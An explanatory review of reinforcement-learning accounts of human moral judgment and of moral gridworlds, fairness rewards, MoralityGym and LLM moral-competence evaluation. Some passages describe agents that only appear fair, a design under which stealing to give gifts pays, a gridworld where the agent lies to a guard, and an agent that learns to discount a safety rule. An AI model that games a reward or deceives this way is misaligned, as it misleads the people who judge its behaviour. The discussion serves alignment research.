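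If the standard interpretation is right, model-free learning can't be equated with following rules, or model-based learning with weighing costs and benefits. In the worked trial, model-free learning strengthens the cost-benefit option and model-based learning strengthens the rule. Someone's preference for the rule option is therefore weak evidence that model-free learning produced it. This is compatible with Cushman (2013), who makes those pairings to explain how people reach a verdict about an action such as pushing. Tahmasebi and colleagues ask how people come to choose one way of deciding over another.

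The team acknowledges that the experiment cannot fully separate learning about strategies from learning about specific acts. Every trial presented the same dilemma, so participants could have learned about sending wagons to reservoirs or about pressing a particular key. Showing that people learn about strategies would require different dilemmas that share the same strategies but little else.

### Learning which strategy works

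*Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* (Maier, Cheung and Lieder, 2025) used 13 dilemmas based on historical events. In one, a ferry is sinking and a man frozen with fear or cold is blocking the rope ladder to the deck. Pushing him off would probably kill him but let the people below escape. Other dilemmas concerned stolen financial records, assisted suicide and animal experiments.

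The researchers randomly assigned people to one of two sets of outcomes. For the first group, the cost-benefit option always turned out well and the rule option badly. If they pushed the man off the ladder, the other passengers survived, and if they didn't, everyone below died. For the second group, the rule option always turned out well. If they pushed the man, he pulled the ladder down with him and everyone below died. If they left him alone, he fell by himself and the others escaped. The cost-benefit option meant acting in some dilemmas and refusing to act in others, so participants couldn't succeed by always answering "yes".

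Across four experiments with 2,328 participants, people moved towards whichever strategy had been working. The table shows how many of the 387 participants in the first experiment chose the cost-benefit option.

| Strategy that turned out well | First dilemma | Last dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Weighing costs and benefits | 51.8% | 68.2% |
| Following the rule | 55.7% | 44.3% |

This is the kind of evidence that Ayars found missing in comparisons of groups with different backgrounds. The two groups began with similar choices, and after 13 decisions their different experiences had left them 24 percentage points apart. The experiments also limit how freely a theorist can describe an action after seeing the judgment, because the researchers named the two strategies in advance and changed how well each one worked.

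The effect on moral judgment, which Cushman set out to explain, was weaker. Before each choice, participants rated how morally right the proposed action was. These ratings changed less than the choices did, and the change was statistically clear in only some of the experiments. Maier and colleagues suggest that some people took the question to be about the act itself, whatever its consequences.

The learning also affected donations of real money, though not strongly. In the second experiment, 380 participants divided £200 between two medical charities, knowing that the researchers would carry out one person's decision. One charity promotes trials that deliberately infect healthy volunteers to speed up vaccine research, and the other supports conventional research. People who had seen cost-benefit choices succeed gave the first charity £97.70 on average, compared with £86.73 from people who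 had seen rule-following succeed (p = .047). In the third experiment, with 834 participants, the overall effect on donations was not statistically significant (p = .061).

The effect was clearer among people whose choices suggested they had learned about strategies. These people also showed it in the fourth experiment, where the donations came about two hours later in what looked like an unrelated study by other researchers. This makes it unlikely that participants were just trying to please the experimenters. But the comparison loses some of the benefit of random assignment, because the team identified these learners from their behavior during the task, and there were many more of them in the group for whom cost-benefit choices worked.

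### How much of this learning is model-free?

Maier and colleagues found little sign of model-free learning. In their second experiment, model-based learning about strategies best explained 79% of participants in the group that saw cost-benefit choices succeed. In the other group, model-based learning about whether to act or do nothing best explained 62%. Each group had also come to expect better results in new dilemmas from actions that fitted the strategy that had worked for them.

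The team also asked participants to imagine harmless versions of violent acts, such as firing a fake gun at a fellow actor, much as Cushman had in earlier research. If seeing rule-breaking end badly had created a model-free aversion, the group that saw this should have found the acts more upsetting, but they didn't. This is only weak evidence against model-free learning, because people could learn a negative value for the strategy of breaking rules without feeling discomfort at a particular act. Maier and colleagues also caution that they didn't design their experiments to separate the two kinds of learning.

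The results may differ partly because the tasks did. Tahmasebi and colleagues' participants faced one dilemma 125 times, while Maier and colleagues' participants read 13 different stories. Outside morality, Held (2025) found that people became more model-based after practicing a game whose starting situation changed often than after practicing one where it usually stayed the same. When a situation keeps recurring, repeating what worked last time takes little effort and is usually good enough. By the same reasoning, stored values should matter most for familiar moral choices, such as whether to tell a small lie, and least for strange dilemmas such as the footbridge.

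## What does Haas's "Moral Gridworlds" propose, and what has been tested since?

In *Moral Gridworlds* (2020), the philosopher Julia Haas proposed using reinforcement learning to model artificial moral cognition, the processes by which an artificial agent values and responds to morally relevant features of a situation. Haas described a suite of environments in which agents would learn to value moral content, including an example gridworld where an agent trades profit against fairness. Haas calls this a theoretical proposal in the subtitle and reports no trained agent in the abstract. In *Background knowledge and State of the Art*, a chapter of a thesis on machine ethics, Rémy Chaput also describes moral gridworlds as an idea for training agents.

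Chaput explains that the agent in a gridworld stands in one cell and can either act there or move to a neighboring cell. In Cushman's teaching example, the large reward came from reaching a goal square. Haas wanted agents to attach value to moral actions and states of affairs as well, and perhaps to abstract representations.

The proposal grew out of Haas's view of human moral judgment. The philosopher Joshua May had argued that people reach moral judgments by inference from rules, citing evidence that they consider consequences, personal harm and other factors. In *Valuation mechanisms in moral cognition*, Haas (2019) replied that general-purpose mechanisms for assigning value could explain the same evidence. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *How the evaluative nature of the mind might help* describes a later seminar where Haas argued that assigning value is a basic function of the mind.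 On this view, it influences even where people look, and people can value abstract things such as equality or justice as well as food.

Haas thought this would help with what she called the translation problem, the difficulty of turning insights about human values into something engineers can build. *Passing the Moral Turing Test* (Haas 2020) argued that reinforcement learning makes this problem easier to solve, because researchers can use its principles both to study human moral cognition and to design artificial systems. But even if the human brain learns the value of justice in this way, it is still unclear which rewards teach it, and someone has to supply those rewards for an artificial agent.

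### The Ultimatum Game

Haas's example uses the Ultimatum Game, which Werner Güth and colleagues introduced in 1982. A proposer receives some money and offers a share of it to a responder. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed; otherwise, both get nothing.

In the ultimatum game, proposers commonly offer 40% to 50% of the money, and responders often reject offers below about 20%, although the averages vary between societies. If players cared only about money, responders would accept any offer above zero, and proposers who expected this would offer as little as possible. Designers can compare an agent's offers with those people typically make. Haas claimed only that the game appears to track fairness, and on this view a benchmark of human behavior doesn't have to explain how fairness works.

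An agent could match the human pattern without valuing fairness. In an example that is not Haas's, a proposer has ten units to divide and considers offering either 2 or 5. Responders always accept 5, so that offer earns the proposer 5 units. The proposer's expected earnings from offering 2 depend on how often responders accept it.

| Situation | Value of offering 2 | Value of offering 5 | Best offer |
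|---|---|---|---|
| Responders accept 2 half the time | 0.5 × 8 = 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Responders accept 2 on 90% of occasions | 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 | 5 | 2 |
| The same, with a penalty of 1 per unit of unfairness | 7.2 − 3 = 4.2 | 5 | 5 |

In the first situation, the agent looks fair although it seeks only profit, and it offers 2 when responders become less demanding. The penalty in the last row applies to each unit by which an offer falls short of an even split, and an offer of 2 falls three units short. If the penalty is c per unit, offering 2 is worth 7.2 − 3c, which is less than the 5 from an even split once c is above about 0.73. With a smaller penalty, the agent would still offer 2.

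Researchers therefore have to change the reward for fairness to find out whether an agent values it. Economists do something similar with the impunity game, in which a responder who refuses gets nothing but the proposer keeps their own share, so fear of refusal gives the proposer no reason to be generous. Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara (2025), in *Moral preferences in ultimatum and impunity games*, used both games in experiments with 2,572 people. Researchers could test an artificial proposer with the same two games.

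*Cognitive Models as Simulators* (2022) later trained reinforcement-learning agents to play the Ultimatum Game against a computer model of a human responder, which is cheaper and faster than recruiting people. The agents learned to adapt their behavior to the simulated responder's emotional state. This social skill would also help a proposer interested only in profit, who would benefit from knowing when a responder is likely to refuse.

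### One reward or several objectives

The penalty c combines profit and fairness into a single reward. The designer has to choose the size of the penalty before the agent starts learning, and a poor choice may be hard to notice. In the first row of the table, for example, penalties of 0 and 1 lead to the same offer.

Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps the scores for profit and fairness separate. If responders accept offers of 2 on 90% of occasions, offering 2 scores 7.2 for profit and −3 for fairness, while offering 5 scores 5 and 0. If they accept offers of 1 half the time, offering 1 scores 4.5 and −4. This is worse than offering 5 on both counts, so the agent can discard it however much fairness matters. Offering 2 is more profitable than offering 5 but less fair. The agent can learn both strategies and leave the choice until someone decides how to weigh profit against fairness.

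Haas noted that interest in a third consideration, honesty, might add to the case for the multi-objective approach. Chaput gives another reason to keep values separate. If they are combined into a single moral score, an agent that fully satisfies every value except one can receive the same score as an agent that partly satisfies them all.

The problem remains if the designer uses several scores but later adds them together. Chaput discusses a 2021 design by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues that separates the reward for the agent's own task from two ethical rewards, one for praiseworthy actions and one that penalizes breaking norms. The agent maximizes the sum of the two ethical rewards, so it could gain overall by stealing something to give as a present. Keeping every value separate would make this trade-off visible, but someone would still have to decide whether it was acceptable.

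### What Haas takes from Cushman

Haas's reference list includes Crockett's *Models of morality* and a 2015 paper by Cushman, *From moral concern to moral constraint*. It does not include the 2013 paper where Cushman set out the two-system theory, although Haas had cited that paper in the 2019 commentary. The abstract of *Moral Gridworlds* doesn't mention model-free or model-based learning. The proposal does clearly share with Cushman's work the broader idea that reward learning can account for moral cognition.

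Elsewhere Haas has disagreed with Cushman about the details. She reads his 2015 paper as explaining moral cognition by a model-free habit system and socially learned moral rules. Her own view is closer to Crockett's three-system theory. She thinks that at least three decision-making systems are involved and that their interactions help explain why moral behavior sometimes breaks down. The fairness gridworld does not test either view, because both model-free and model-based agents could play it.

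Shortly before Haas's paper, Burr and Keeling connected the two kinds of learning to machine morality more directly in *Building machines that learn and think about morality*. They drew on Greene's account of quick and deliberate moral thinking and didn't cite Cushman or Crockett. They suggested that artificial agents should switch between the two kinds of learning, as people seem to, because model-free learning works poorly outside the situations in which an agent learned. They also warned against assuming that habit and reason map neatly onto the two algorithms.

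Burr and Keeling had doubts about using people as the model. People's mental shortcuts make them respond to things that many philosophers consider morally irrelevant, such as how far away a suffering person is. Designers could aim for an ideal moral reasoner instead, but philosophers don't agree on what that would be, and principles that seem sound in familiar cases can give strange results in new ones. The same difficulty applies to the Ultimatum Game, because an agent that makes typical human offers is not necessarily making fair ones.

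### Algorithm and reward are separate choices

Cushman paired model-free learning with action-based value and model-based learning with outcome-based value, while accepting that either algorithm can work with either kind of reward. The pairing is a claim about how the human mind happens to work. The designer of an artificial agent chooses the algorithm and the reward function separately, so there is no reason to expect the same pairing.

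Suppose a negotiating agent loses 10 points for every lie it tells, whatever the lie leads to. If the agent is model-based, it still plans, but it includes this loss when it predicts the result of each plan and lies only if the predicted gain from lying exceeds 10 points. Now suppose a model-free agent earns points only when the other party ends up satisfied. If lies usually leave people dissatisfied, the agent will store a low value for lying, even though its designer rewarded only outcomes.

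The Ultimatum Game example allows the same choice. The penalty in the table applied to the offer, whether or not the responder accepted it. A designer could instead penalize only the unequal division that results when the responder accepts. This happens 90% of the time, so the penalty would have to exceed about 0.81 per unit, instead of 0.73, to make the agent offer 5. Both kinds of learner could learn from either penalty.

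*Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas* (2023) studied how reinforcement-learning agents choose when individual and shared interests conflict. The agents received rewards representing different ethical systems, some based on consequences and others on norms. Moral differences between such agents come from what their designers choose to reward.

The algorithm still affects how quickly an agent adjusts when circumstances change. As in the corridor example, a model-free negotiator would adjust more slowly than a model-based one if lies stopped leaving people dissatisfied. Neither is safer in general, because the model-free negotiator would be just as slow to abandon a habit that had become harmful.

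### Does an agent keep helping when it costs more?

In *Doing the right thing for the right reason* (2023), Mao, Reinecke and colleagues, including Haas, tested trained agents in a simulated world inspired partly by Haas's proposal. They reasoned that someone who helps for moral reasons should be less easily put off when helping requires more sacrifice than someone who helps for selfish ones. Similarly, a volunteer who leaves when an attractive colleague does probably wasn't there to help the charity. Psychologists use similar methods with animals, including tests that lower the value of a reward.

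The world contained a tall agent and a short agent, and both ate fruit. The tall one could pick from trees and shrubs and digest everything. The short one could digest only yellow fruit, could not reach the trees, and succeeded in only 30% of its attempts to pick from shrubs. The researchers counted an act of helping when the short agent failed to get a yellow fruit and the tall agent then picked it and dropped it for the short one to eat. They placed a stretch of desert between the yellow fruit and the red so that the tall agent would lose eating time by crossing it to help.

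The tall agent's reward had a fairness term:

r′ = r − β max(R_tall − R_short, 0)

Here r is the reward the tall agent has just received from eating, and r′ is the reward it learns from. R_tall and R_short are running totals of each agent's rewards, in which rewards count for less as they age. The term reduces the tall agent's reward only when it is ahead. If its total is 10 and the short agent's is 4, the term subtracts 4.5 from its reward when β is 0.75 and 1.5 when β is 0.25.

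The team trained three tall agents, with β at 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, on deserts of up to 15 squares, then tested them on deserts of up to 20, including intermediate sizes not used in training. The agent with the highest β consistently helped more than the middle one as helping required more sacrifice. The agent with the lowest β stopped helping altogether once helping required any sacrifice.

Mao and colleagues did not conclude that the first agent was more moral, because it might have been slow to react to costs of any kind, and they had not yet tested it on a morally neutral task. They also thought it unlikely that the agents would behave differently if the short agent were absent. The fairness term depends on the gap between the two totals, so the tall agent could reduce the penalty by eating less as well as by helping.

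These agents are an example of model-free training with rewards for outcomes, since nobody rewarded the tall agent for the act of handing over fruit. But "model-free" describes only the training algorithm. Each agent's neural network had a memory, and after training it could adapt to a new desert without further changes to its connections. Mao and colleagues point to evidence that networks trained this way can learn to plan. We therefore can't tell from the training algorithm whether the finished agent chooses by stored values or by predicted outcomes, so researchers have to test its behavior, as they do with rats.

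### Trolley problems for artificial agents

Other researchers have built the trolley problem into gridworlds. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), a trolley moves one square at each step, and the agent can stand on a switch to divert it or push a large man into its path. In one version, a guard protects the man, and the agent has to lie to the guard before it can push. The paper uses these gridworlds to compare voting systems, which combine the verdicts of several ethical theories when a designer is unsure which one is right.

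*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) provides a much larger set of 98 environments. In one of them, a trolley will kill five people if the agent does nothing. Flipping a switch sends it towards three people instead, and pushing a bystander onto the track kills only the bystander. The basic reward gives the agent 100 points for reaching its goal and deducts 100 if the agent is harmed and one for each step. It includes nothing for protecting other people.

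Morality enters through a ranked list of norms. Two apply in this environment. "Minimize harm" is outcome-based and scores a choice by the share of five possible deaths it avoids, while "avoid personal harm" is action-based and gives 0 for pushing and 1 for anything else. Each norm gets a weight large enough that a small improvement on a higher norm outweighs everything below it. With two norms and the authors' example settings, the weights are 200 and 1, and the overall score is the weighted average. Applying their formula to the three choices gives these scores:

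| Choice | Deaths | Score with "avoid personal harm" first | Score with "minimize harm" first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Flip the switch | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

This resembles Cushman's distinction between actions and outcomes, but here the distinction is in the norms, and the scores apply to any agent regardless of how it learned. When the ranking puts avoiding personal harm first, doing nothing scores almost as well as flipping the switch, although two more people die. Users of the benchmark should therefore check the score for each norm as well as the total. Rosen and colleagues found that standard methods for training agents under safety constraints had important limitations in these environments.

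*Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024) cites Haas and criticizes moral gridworlds as too simple to support more than narrow ethical questions. It recommends text-based games instead. In MoralityGym, for example, the agent receives a list of each character's position and whether it is a human, an animal or a robot, so it never has to work out for itself that somebody is in danger. But this simplicity also lets researchers know exactly what each action causes, which makes it easier to tell a moral failure from a misunderstanding.

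### Learning when to follow a rule

MoralityGym fixes its ranking of norms in advance. *A reinforcement-learning meta-control architecture*, a 2023 workshop paper, describes a model that learns how much weight to give to moral rules and how much to cost-benefit reasoning. A large online experiment on how people learn to make moral decisions confirmed the model's predictions.

They suggest that the same design could make artificial agents safer. The experiment supports the model as a description of people, but that does not show that the design would make agents safer. People in the experiments by Maier and colleagues came to rely on whichever strategy had turned out well, and an artificial agent that learned this way could be misled by luck. If breaking a safety rule happened to cause no accidents during training, the agent would learn to give the rule less weight.

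### From gridworlds to language models

Haas's recent work concerns large language models. *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper in *Nature*, argues that evaluators need to look beyond moral performance, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, to moral competence, because people already use these models for companionship and medical advice and will increasingly let the models act on their behalf.

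The proposer that offers 5 only because responders would refuse 2 has good moral performance, but an observer couldn't tell from its offers alone that it will become less generous when responders become less demanding. Similarly, a language model that gives good moral advice might be responding to the morally important facts or to some feature of the question that usually accompanies them. Evaluators could try to find out which by changing one while holding the other fixed, much as Mao and colleagues changed how much an agent had to give up to help.
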